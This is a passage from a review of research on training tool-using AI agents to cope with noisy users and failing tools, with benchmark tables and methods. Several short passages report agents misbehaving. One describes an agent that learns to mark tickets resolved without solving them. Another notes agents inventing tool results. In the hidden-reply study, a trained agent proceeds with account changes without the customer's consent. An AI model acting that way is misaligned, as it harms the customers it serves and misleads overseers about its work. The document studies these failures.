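
| Training | Noisy | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50% | 22.25% |
| Fixed noise level, no schedule | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| No training | 11.75% | 13.75% |

Each score comes from 400 attempts (100 tasks, four attempts each). Under noise, the agent trained with the full method succeeded 86 times, and the agent with clean training succeeded 64 times. On clean tasks, they differed by only four successes, which could easily be luck.

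Training with noise in every rollout was worse than training with none, even on the noisy test. Clean training raised the clean score by 7.5 points, but constant noise raised it by only one, so the agent trained with constant noise had barely learned the tasks. This is probably because the model rarely solved these tasks to begin with, and constant noise left even fewer groups of rollouts with a training signal.

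The schedule mattered much less. Without it, the agent had six fewer successes on noisy tasks and three fewer on clean ones. So the experiment strongly supports keeping some rollouts clean but gives little support for adding noise gradually. Their effects are hard to separate, because without clean rollouts the training has no gap to guide the schedule. An agent might also be able to handle noise in every rollout late in training, after it has learned the task.

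Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used less noise in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*. They trained a 3B model to plan trips using tools that failed at random, at rates from 0% to 10% per call, and tested it with tools that always worked. Failure rates of up to 5% made little difference, but 10% clearly lowered the score. Their demonstrations averaged 9.2 tool calls. Over that many calls, an agent would encounter at least one failure in 38% of attempts at the 5% rate and 62% at the 10% rate.

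These results measure only the harm from training with noise, because the tests had no failures for the agent to recover from. The training also compared each rollout with a single average for its group, so a rollout could get a low score just because its tools failed more often. When a tool failed, the agent saw an error message that the tool was "not available", although the next call would probably have worked. This could have taught the agent to abandon useful tools.

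Training on too many difficult tasks can cause a similar problem. When Wu and colleagues trained the same model on 1,000 easy tasks, it solved 45.3% of the test tasks. With 1,000 hard tasks it solved only 25.9%, and with a mixture it solved 49.9%. The hard tasks required plans that met several constraints at once, and the model succeeded too rarely to learn even the basics.

### The same approach in LongCat

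LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 has 560 billion parameters and uses about 27 billion at a time. Meituan trained it in over 10,000 automatically generated environments from more than 20 domains. Meituan added instruction noise and tool noise in stages and, as in NoisyAgent, decided when to add more by comparing the model's performance with and without noise. It also trained a version without noise for comparison.

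| | Before reinforcement learning | Clean training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench, clean | 10.0% | 28.6% | 29.3% |
| VitaBench, noisy | 6.3% | 13.3% | 20.5% |
| VitaBench, retention | 63% | 47% | 70% |
| *τ²-Bench*, clean | 78.8% | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| *τ²-Bench*, noisy | 58.8% | 62.2% | 67.1% |
| *τ²-Bench*, retention | 75% | 71% | 76% |

On VitaBench, clean training added 18.6 points under clean conditions but only 7.0 under noise. Much of that improvement therefore depended on clean conditions. Noise training added 19.3 points under clean conditions and 14.2 under noise. In both benchmarks, clean training lowered retention, and noise training raised it to slightly above its original level.

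The disturbance gap on *τ²-Bench* shrank much less, from 24.9 points after clean training to 21.1 after noise training. Meituan compares only training with and without noise, so the results don't show whether the gradual schedule was necessary.

### What AgentNoiseBench measures

NoisyAgent's noisy tests come from *AgentNoiseBench*, a benchmark by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026). They studied logs of people using agents and picked out disturbances that were common and harmful. Their user noise includes NoisyAgent's three types, plus customers who drift off topic and customers who probe the limits of what the agent knows. Their tool noise consists of failures, incomplete replies, factual errors, misleading content and redundant information.

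A language model generates the noise from a prompt. The researchers tuned that prompt to hurt the performance of a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while keeping the task solvable. They then used the same prompt for every agent, which makes comparisons fair. But because the noise is unusually harmful, the losses are a poor measure of how much performance an agent would lose in everyday use.

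They tested 24 models on samples of three kinds of task. These averages come from their published scores:

| | Clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| *τ²-Bench* | 64% | 56% | 42% |
| VitaBench | 41% | 33% | 32% |
| Search questions | 36% | not tested | 29% |

Wang and colleagues report that noise reduced success rates by an average of 20.8% relative to runs without noise. They conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise, arguing that a model can often guess what a confused customer means but not what a database contains. On τ²-Bench, tool noise lowered scores by 22 points and user noise by 7, which supports their conclusion, but on VitaBench the two were almost equally harmful.

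They also conclude that reasoning ability has little to do with robustness, because reasoning models sometimes treat noise as meaningful and build an elaborate but wrong argument on it. But models differ in more than reasoning, so comparing different models doesn't isolate its effect. They also tested some models with reasoning turned on and off. With tool noise on *τ²-Bench*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet kept 78% of its noise-free success rate with reasoning and 68% without it, and GLM-4.6 kept 75% and 65%. Reasoning made little difference for a few other models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

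The results for individual types of noise are less reliable. The main text describes contradictory instructions as the most harmful user noise and ambiguity as fairly harmless, but in the detailed retail results, ambiguity was the most harmful type for every model. In the airline results, each model scores exactly the same with customers who probe limits as it does under clean conditions, which looks like a copying error.

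### Does noise training help with other faults?

Eight of NoisyAgent's 12 authors also worked on AgentNoiseBench, and NoisyAgent trains on nearly the same categories of noise that AgentNoiseBench tests. The training and test tasks also overlap. *Learning to Act under Noise* describes its training tasks as automatically generated in the main text, but according to an appendix, they came from *τ²-Bench* and VitaBench, the benchmarks the tests are based on.

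The comparison with clean training is still fair, because both models practiced on the same tasks. It shows that agents can learn to handle kinds of noise they have practiced with, but not that they would cope with faults missing from both the training and the test, such as an expired login or out-of-date records.

LongCat is better evidence of transfer to new tasks because its training environments were generated separately, but its noise comes from the same company and the same two families. AgentRobustBench provides evidence of transfer to new faults. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained without runtime errors handled them better if its training included other disturbances.

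*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Amazon, tested transfer between domains. The team trained Qwen3-4B on retail tasks in which tools failed or returned wrong data, and controlled what each situation required. In some rollouts a retry could work, in others the agent had to switch to a different tool, and in a few nothing could work. Without this control, an agent that always retries may look robust only because the fault went away by chance.

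| Success with tool faults | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New retail tasks | 20.1% | 26.4% |
| Airline tasks | 30.7% | 33.4% |
| A separate tool-calling benchmark | 13.5% | 15.0% |
| Telecom tasks | 19.3% | 20.2% |

The model improved on new retail tasks, and its clean score stayed at about 64%. Gains outside retail were small, with a difference of three tasks out of 200 on the tool-calling benchmark. The same nine types of fault were used throughout, so the results test whether the training carries over to new domains, but not to new faults. Chen and colleagues used one average for clean and noisy rollouts and the model still improved, which shows that training can help without separate averages.

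Written advice helped more than training. The untrained model's success rate on the new retail tasks rose to 36.9% when the researchers gave it a guide to the tools that included the chances of recovering from each fault and a list of substitutes. With both the guide and the training, the rate reached 40.8%. A guide may therefore be the better first remedy for faults that a developer can foresee.

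Practice with difficult users may not work as well. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that standard training with users who leave out information did not consistently recover the lost performance.

### Useful noise and broken software

Results like these don't excuse an unreliable training environment, even though real software is unreliable too, because faults in the environment can teach agents the wrong behavior. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes such faults in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, a guest post on the site Latent Space.

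In one of her examples, a sales agent works with a simulated customer database that returns records several minutes old when under heavy load. The agent makes a sensible decision based on those records but gets a low reward because the real state has changed. After enough of these episodes, it learns to send generic emails and avoid the sales process it was supposed to manage.

Out-of-date records, one of the nine faults in Bench2Robust, can also be useful noise. For example, a delivered order may appear as pending. The agent can look the order up again or compare it with other records, and the final check uses the true state of the database, so an agent that verifies what it reads can still earn the reward.

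The same is true of timeouts. If a call returns an error and a second attempt can succeed, the agent can learn to retry. Auriel W describes environments that instead return a default value when a call takes too long. This looks like a normal result, so the agent learns that the call always works and never learns to retry.

So deliberate noise has to leave the task solvable and the reward correct. Random mistakes in the reward mostly slow learning, but mistakes that repeatedly punish the same good behavior teach the agent to avoid it. Repeatedly rewarding bad behavior is just as harmful. If a customer-service environment rewards the agent for marking a ticket as resolved, the agent learns to do that whether or not it has solved the customer's problem.

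Meituan had to guard against such faults while deliberately adding noise. Its software makes environments more complex by adding tools, and each new tool may need data from other tools. If the data don't match, a correct series of calls can fail, and the agent gets a low reward for a good solution. The software therefore adds a tool only when everything it depends on is already there.

Noise can also break the reward even when competent people design it. When Bench2Robust blocks every route to a solution, the agent should stop and hand the problem to a person. But the benchmark's check gives no credit for stopping correctly, so Chen and colleagues don't claim that the agent learned from its rewards when to stop. AgentRobustBench's check has a similar flaw when a login has expired.

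Auriel W recommends fixing the environment first if it causes more than 5% of episodes to fail. This is compatible with NoisyAgent's 50% limit, which applies to noise that the builders control and can switch off. She also counts overly clean simulated data as a fault, because an agent that never sees typos or missing fields in training will have trouble with them later.

Builders can check for both kinds of problem by running a known correct solution through the noisy environment, with retries and second lookups where needed. If that solution doesn't earn the full reward, the environment has an error, and an agent trained in it will learn from incorrect rewards.

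## Users who leave things out or change their minds

Training with noise helped agents cope with failing tools and rambling customers. It is less clear whether training can prepare agents for customers who leave out necessary information or change their minds halfway through. Several research groups have measured how much such customers hurt agents' performance, and one found that the usual kind of training with them didn't help.

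### The same facts, one message at a time

A simple way to make a simulated user leave things out at first is to spread a request over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 600 requests. In one of them, a math problem, Jay wants to have 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the simulated user first asks only how long Jay will take to get ready for his snowball fight, then reveals the other facts one message at a time. The goal and the correct answer stay the same.

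The researchers tested 15 models, ten times on each request. Scores were 39% lower on average when the request came in pieces. As a control, they also gave the models all the pieces at once in a list, and the models kept 95% of their original scores. The rewording therefore explains little of the drop. These are some of the results for GPT-4.1, a leading model of early 2025:

| | Complete request | All pieces at once | One piece per message |
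|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| Math | 91.7% | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| Code | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| Database queries | 93.0% | 86.5% | 46.0% |

Typically, a model answered before it had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on its wrong answer when the real facts arrived. It could try again after each message, and one correct answer was enough to pass, so early mistakes didn't directly lower its score. Most of the drop in performance came from inconsistency. The models' best runs were only 16% worse than with complete requests, but the difference between their best and worst runs more than doubled.

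Forgetting explains only part of this. When the user repeated all the earlier pieces in every message, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1% to 65.3%, still far below the 93.0% it scored with complete requests.

### Customers who get in the way

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, made simulated customers uncooperative in four ways. A program tracked which facts each customer had mentioned, and the researchers reran any conversation in which a necessary fact never came up. They tested five models on 157 tasks from *τ-bench* and 89 travel and restaurant bookings. Averaging retention over the models and both sets of tasks gives:

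| The customer | Retention | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Requests services the agent can't provide | 88% | Looks up the same tool instructions repeatedly, or invents results |
| Chats about unrelated things | 71% | Never makes the booking |
| Gets angry about delays and failures | 89% | Apologizes instead of making progress |
| Sends very short or cut-off messages | 82% | Invents names for a tool's inputs |

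The averages include some very weak agents. GPT-4.1-nano solved only 12% of the *τ-bench* tasks even with cooperative customers. GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest of the five, kept at least 87% of its success with each kind of customer, but customers who combined behaviors were harder for it. On *τ-bench*, its success fell by 0.4 points with angry customers, 6.0 with chatty ones, and 11.7 with customers who were both. The last drop is 5.3 points larger than the other two added together. This is an interaction like the one in the two-by-two example, though part of it could be luck.

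### When the goal itself changes

None of these customers changes her mind about the task. An agent that has misunderstood a customer can recover by adding the missing facts to the ones it has. If her goal changes, the agent must also discard facts that used to be right. A change of goal alters the correct outcome, so it isn't a disturbance in the sense used so far.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) makes a matched comparison by starting with an existing task and writing the conversation backward from it. If the task is to find a restaurant in Brooklyn, the user might first ask for one in New York and then correct herself. The conversation always ends with the original task, so the original check still works. Each conversation contains two new details, two corrections and two switches from a related task.

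| Complete request → changing request | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 99.0% → 80.5% | 98.0% → 82.0% | 96.5% → 79.5% |
| Database queries | 80% → 71% | 75% → 72% | 75% → 68% |
| Web search | 65% → 57% | 51% → 40% | 55% → 52% |
| Software repair | 86% → 80% | 86% → 84% | 86% → 72% |

So newer models still have the problem, even on elementary math. The software results come from only 50 tasks, so Gemini's loss there is a single task. The table also combines users who reveal details late with users who change them. In a separate test on the math problems, accuracy fell as the researchers added more of any one kind of change.

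Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* that a model can go wrong even after a user mentions a different option and then decides against it. The benchmark in *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) includes similar decoys, and keeps a decoy only if following it would change the grader's verdict.

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of changing goals separately from that of a poor opening request. Its benchmark, Drift-Bench++, modifies tasks from WebShop and *τ²-Bench* so that the opening request has a flaw, such as asking for jeans that "fit my budget" without giving the $20 limit. A program checks that the flaw matters. In this example, 14 products are correct with the limit and 25 without it. The user may then change goals during the conversation without announcing it, for example from black jeans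 to grey ones. In the standard setting, the user starts with 10 points of patience. A question uses up 2 points and a rejected proposal uses up 4.

The researchers ran the same tasks with changes of goal switched off and on, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent:

| | Goal fixed | Goal may change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, agent can't ask | 73.4% | 49.9% | 23.5 points |
| Retail, agent can ask | 86.9% | 67.6% | 19.3 points |
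| Airline, agent can't ask | 56.9% | 46.6% | 10.3 points |
| Airline, agent can ask | 62.5% | 55.3% | 7.2 points |
| WebShop, agent can't ask | 61.6% | 52.5% | 9.1 points |
| WebShop, agent can ask | 62.5% | 54.8% | 7.7 points |

When the user's goal stayed fixed, being able to ask questions raised the agent's score by 13.5 points in retail, 5.6 for the airline and less than 1 on WebShop. On all three sets of tasks, changing goals lowered the score of the agent that could ask by more than asking had raised it.

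In retail, the agent typically failed by pursuing an outdated goal. When the agent that could ask questions failed after the user changed their goal in a way that affected the answer, its final result would have satisfied the previous goal 72% of the time, compared with 41% for the airline and 8% on WebShop.

The gaps reflect how hard the situation is as well as how well the agent handles it. A change in what the user wants can take effect just before the program checks a proposal, so an agent can propose exactly what the user wanted a moment earlier and still be wrong. A human assistant would make the same mistake, though the agent can try again if the user has patience left.

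Asking relevant questions isn't enough either. With a more elaborate questioning method on WebShop, 76% of GPT-5.5's questions concerned something it still needed to know, up from 69% with plain questions. But it learned everything it needed in 13% of tasks, down from 20%, and its score fell from 50.8% to 48.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 16,596 sessions from a working agent platform. In 23.7% of the sessions on which two judges agreed, what the user asked for differed in some way from what the user wanted. These sessions took more tool calls and got lower ratings, although harder tasks could cause both.

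### Hiding part of each reply

These tests don't show whether practicing with users who leave things out would help agents. Han Bao and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame tested this in *Not Every User Says It All*. They let the simulated customer speak normally and then hid some of its sentences from the agent, because telling the customer to be vague might also change its goals and behavior.

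Suppose a customer says she wants to return a water bottle, gives the order number, and asks for a refund to her credit card. The agent might see "inaudible" in place of the sentence with the order number. The customer doesn't know that anything is missing. The agent can ask her to repeat it, or sometimes look up the order through her account. This is more like a bad phone line than a forgetful customer, because the agent can see where something was lost. The opening message always arrives complete.

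Each later sentence had a 0%, 20% or 40% chance of being hidden. The researchers trained agents at each rate with GRPO and tested every agent at every rate. They also trained one agent on a mixture of the three rates and another on a rate that rose gradually from 0% to 40%. These are the results for Qwen3.5-4B on the retail tasks of *τ²-Bench*:

| Trained with | Tested with complete replies | Tested with 20% hidden | Tested with 40% hidden |
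|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 40.5% | 32.0% |
| Complete replies | 53.9% | 51.0% | 41.2% |
| 20% hidden | 45.1% | 39.2% | 40.2% |
| 40% hidden | 47.1% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Mixture | 51.0% | 44.1% | 43.1% |
| Gradual rise | 52.9% | 44.1% | 42.2% |

Hiding 40% of sentences lowered the score of the agent trained with complete replies by 12.7 points. Training with 40% hidden didn't recover any of the loss. Each trained agent's score comes from 102 attempts, three at each of 34 tasks. When tested with 40% hidden, the agent trained with complete replies succeeded 42 times, the one trained with 40% hidden 40 times, and the one trained on the mixture 44 times, differences small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

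The usual measures of robustness are misleading here. When the researchers hid sentences, the agent trained at the 40% rate lost only 7.9 points and kept 83% of its success, compared with 76% for the agent trained with complete replies. The agent trained at the 40% rate looks more robust on both measures, but only because it did worse with complete replies, and it did no better than the other agent with incomplete ones.

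On ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions, the 4B agent trained with complete replies scored 74.6% at the 40% rate, and the agents trained with hidden sentences scored between 74.8% and 77.8%. In another part of the study, three training runs with identical settings differed by as much as 6.1 points, so a 3-point advantage from a single run is weak evidence that hiding sentences helps. Results with a 2B model showed no clear benefit either.

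### Why asking more questions didn't help

One possible remedy is to tell the agent that replies may be incomplete and that it should ask the customer to repeat herself. On ToolWOZ, this instruction made agents ask five times as often after a hidden sentence. At the 40% rate, success rose by 1.9 points for the untrained 4B model and fell by 1.2 points for the one trained with complete replies.

To find out why, Bao and colleagues copied 150 conversations at a point where something important seemed to have been lost, and continued the copies in different ways. Restoring the customer's original reply raised the average reward by 11 points. Making the agent ask once, at that point, recovered 41% of this gain, while making it ask every time a sentence was hidden recovered only 12%.

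The researchers later found that they had mislabeled some of these conversations. In 39 of them, the hidden text contained no detail that the booking required. In the 105 with correct labels, asking once recovered 25% of the gain.

They conclude that the agent's problem is not knowing which requirement is still open, rather than asking too few questions. When they asked the 4B agents which booking details were missing, the agents named 62–65% of the missing details, but also 53–58% of those they had already received. A much larger model named 75% of the missing details and 2% of those already received. These figures partly depend on the same faulty labels.

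That can't be the whole explanation, because telling the agent which details were missing recovered only 14% of the gain. An agent may know that it lacks a date and still not act usefully on that. The researchers estimate that missing identifiers also explain only about one point of the 12.7-point loss on *τ²-Bench*. When an order number, address or similar detail was hidden during training at the 40% rate, the agent asked for it in 76% of cases, and 94% of these gaps closed, mostly because the customer repeated the detail.

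Training with complete replies also made the agent more likely to act without permission, which success rates don't measure. When the customer's "yes" to a proposed change was hidden, the 4B agent went ahead anyway 18% of the time before training and 78% of the time after. The check covers only the final database, so the agent had no incentive to wait for permission.

### STAGPO: comparing turns instead of whole conversations

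If a booking succeeds, GRPO gives a turn that asked for the missing date the same credit as one that repeated a failed search. Adding a direct bonus for useful questions didn't work. The bonus provided a signal different from the ordinary reward in only 2–7% of rollout groups.

Bao and colleagues therefore developed STAGPO (state-grouped policy optimization), which compares turns taken in similar situations. Before each action, the agent writes a note, hidden from the customer, that lists what the task requires, what is missing, and what the last tool calls returned. A program reduces the note to a short key, such as "booking a restaurant; area, food and party size known; last search returned results". If at least three rollouts of the same task reach the same key, the program compares what happened next.

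Leaving out a cap on the added term, turn $t$ of rollout $i$ gets the score

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \frac{G_{i,t} - \bar{G}}{\sigma}, \qquad G_{i,t} = 0.95^{\,T_i - t}\, r_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the ordinary GRPO score, $r_i$ is the reward, and $T_i$ is the rollout's last turn. $\bar{G}$ is the average of $G$ over the turns with the same key, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the task's rewards. The factor of 0.95 favors turns that lead to success sooner.

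In an example adapted from the paper, four of eight rollouts succeed, so $\sigma$ is 0.5. Three of the eight reach a point where the agent knows everything except the day:

| What the agent does | What happens | GRPO | STAGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the day | Succeeds 3 turns later | +1.00 | +1.63 |
| Asks for the day | Succeeds 5 turns later | +1.00 | +1.46 |
| Books without it | Fails | −1.00 | −2.09 |

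The note doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If the agent makes the same mistake in every rollout, the turns still end up in the same group.

On ToolWOZ, with 40% of sentences hidden in both training and testing, the 2B agent averaged 76.8% with STAGPO and 72.0% with GRPO over three training runs each. The worst STAGPO run (75.7%) beat the best GRPO run (75.2%). The 4B agent scored 81.5% with STAGPO and 74.8% with GRPO, from one run each. The lead was less certain on *τ²-Bench*. There, the 4B agent trained with STAGPO scored only one point above the one trained on the mixture, and STAGPO also gave partial credit for failed tasks.

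The benefit comes from comparing the notes. A 2B agent that wrote the notes but trained with ordinary GRPO scores got only 60.1% on ToolWOZ. STAGPO also needed the model to first imitate 33 of its own successful conversations. Without that step, it scored 67.1%, below GRPO.

Most of STAGPO's advantage doesn't come from practice with incomplete replies. The researchers also trained agents with two other methods, UserRL and InfoPO. Their detailed results allow a comparison of agents trained with complete replies and agents trained at the 40% rate, all tested on ToolWOZ at the 40% rate:

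| | 2B, complete replies | 2B, 40% hidden | 4B, complete replies | 4B, 40% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.7% | 62.1% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| GRPO with head start | 67.1% | 62.5% | 80.6% | 77.2% |
| UserRL | 66.4% | 57.9% | 70.3% | 59.1% |
| InfoPO | 74.8% | 74.0% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| STAGPO | 72.9% | 76.8% | 80.8% | 81.5% |

(The 62.1% and the 72.0% above both come from GRPO at the 40% rate. The runs behind the higher figure used different settings and a validation test to choose the best saved version of the model.)

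Better credit assignment helped the 2B and 4B agents more than a more realistic customer did. Training on incomplete replies noticeably improved results only with STAGPO, by 3.9 points for the 2B agent and 0.7 for the 4B agent. The 4B agent did nearly as well when STAGPO trained it on complete replies.

### Why did noise training help when hidden replies didn't?

NoisyAgent succeeded about four points more often under noise than an agent with clean training. The experiment with hidden replies on *τ²-Bench* could easily have missed an effect of that size, because with 102 attempts per score, chance alone typically moves a score by about five points. But its results don't suggest that it missed a benefit. Bao and colleagues compared the 4B agents trained with sentences hidden at fixed rates to the agent trained on complete replies, at four stages of training and three test rates. The agents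 trained with hidden sentences did worse in 22 of the 24 comparisons, by 7.2 points on average.

#### Lost information or recoverable faults

When a tool returns an error, the agent can see that something went wrong, and trying again often works, but a sentence hidden from the agent may contain a preference that only the customer knows. Bao and colleagues emphasize this difference. Their method removes information that the reward depends on. NoisyAgent also trains with ambiguous customers, but the main results in *Learning to Act under Noise* don't separate the effects of noisy customers and noisy tools, so the tools could account for most of its gain.

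Training has worked in several studies where the user eventually gives all the information. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, used a copy of a model that saw the complete request to teach another copy that saw it in pieces. After training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92–100% of their performance on complete requests. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) used reinforcement learning that also rewards a model for holding back when it can't yet answer. Training started with short conversations and gradually moved to longer ones, which the paper describes as critical for stable training.

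Shim and colleagues trained a 3B model to imitate successful conversations. Adding uncooperative customers to the examples raised its average success rate from 78.8% to 86.9%. About 60% of that gain came from customers who asked for unavailable services. When customers sent very short or cut-off messages, the closest match to hidden sentences, the success rate rose only from 73.0% to 78.4%.

These results fit the idea that lost information is the problem, but they don't test it. The studies used different models and tasks, and two of them trained on examples instead of using reinforcement learning. Customers also usually repeated a lost identifier when the agent asked, which weakens the idea. A direct test would train the same model on the same tasks, once with hidden replies and once with failing tools, with both conditions lowering the success rate by the same amount before training.

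#### Clean rollouts and separate averages

NoisyAgent's separate averages for clean and noisy rollouts probably don't explain the difference. In the runs with a fixed rate, all rollouts of a task had the same share of sentences hidden, so GRPO never compared a clean rollout with a noisy one. Bench2Robust, a paper from Amazon, also reports an improvement from noise training with a single average.

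The share of clean practice may matter more. An agent trained at the 40% rate rarely had a complete conversation, and NoisyAgent also did badly when every rollout was noisy. But neither the mixture, which left about a third of the training samples clean, nor the gradual schedule, which began with complete replies, brought a clear benefit. Bao and colleagues' gradual schedule followed a fixed timetable, and they didn't test NoisyAgent's rule of adding noise only after the agent has adapted to the current level.

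#### Model size and amount of practice

The agents in the hidden-reply study had 2 or 4 billion parameters, while NoisyAgent used models with 8 and 32 billion. Small models can learn to handle faults, since a 3B model in AgentRobustBench and a 4B model in Bench2Robust both improved. But working out what a customer has left out may be harder than retrying a tool, and the much larger model was far better at telling which details it had received and which were missing. Bao and colleagues didn't train a model larger than 4B.

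The amount of practice differed even more. Each training step in the hidden-reply study used 64 conversations, eight for each of eight tasks. NoisyAgent used 2,048, with 64 for each of 32 tasks. Over a whole run, that comes to about 5,000 conversations on *τ²-Bench* for the hidden-reply study and about 200,000 for NoisyAgent. The hidden-reply agents also trained on only 80 retail tasks or 120 booking tasks. With so few, an agent could improve at those particular tasks without learning a general habit of checking what it still needs. Nobody has varied the number of tasks or conversations to see whether more practice with incomplete replies would help.
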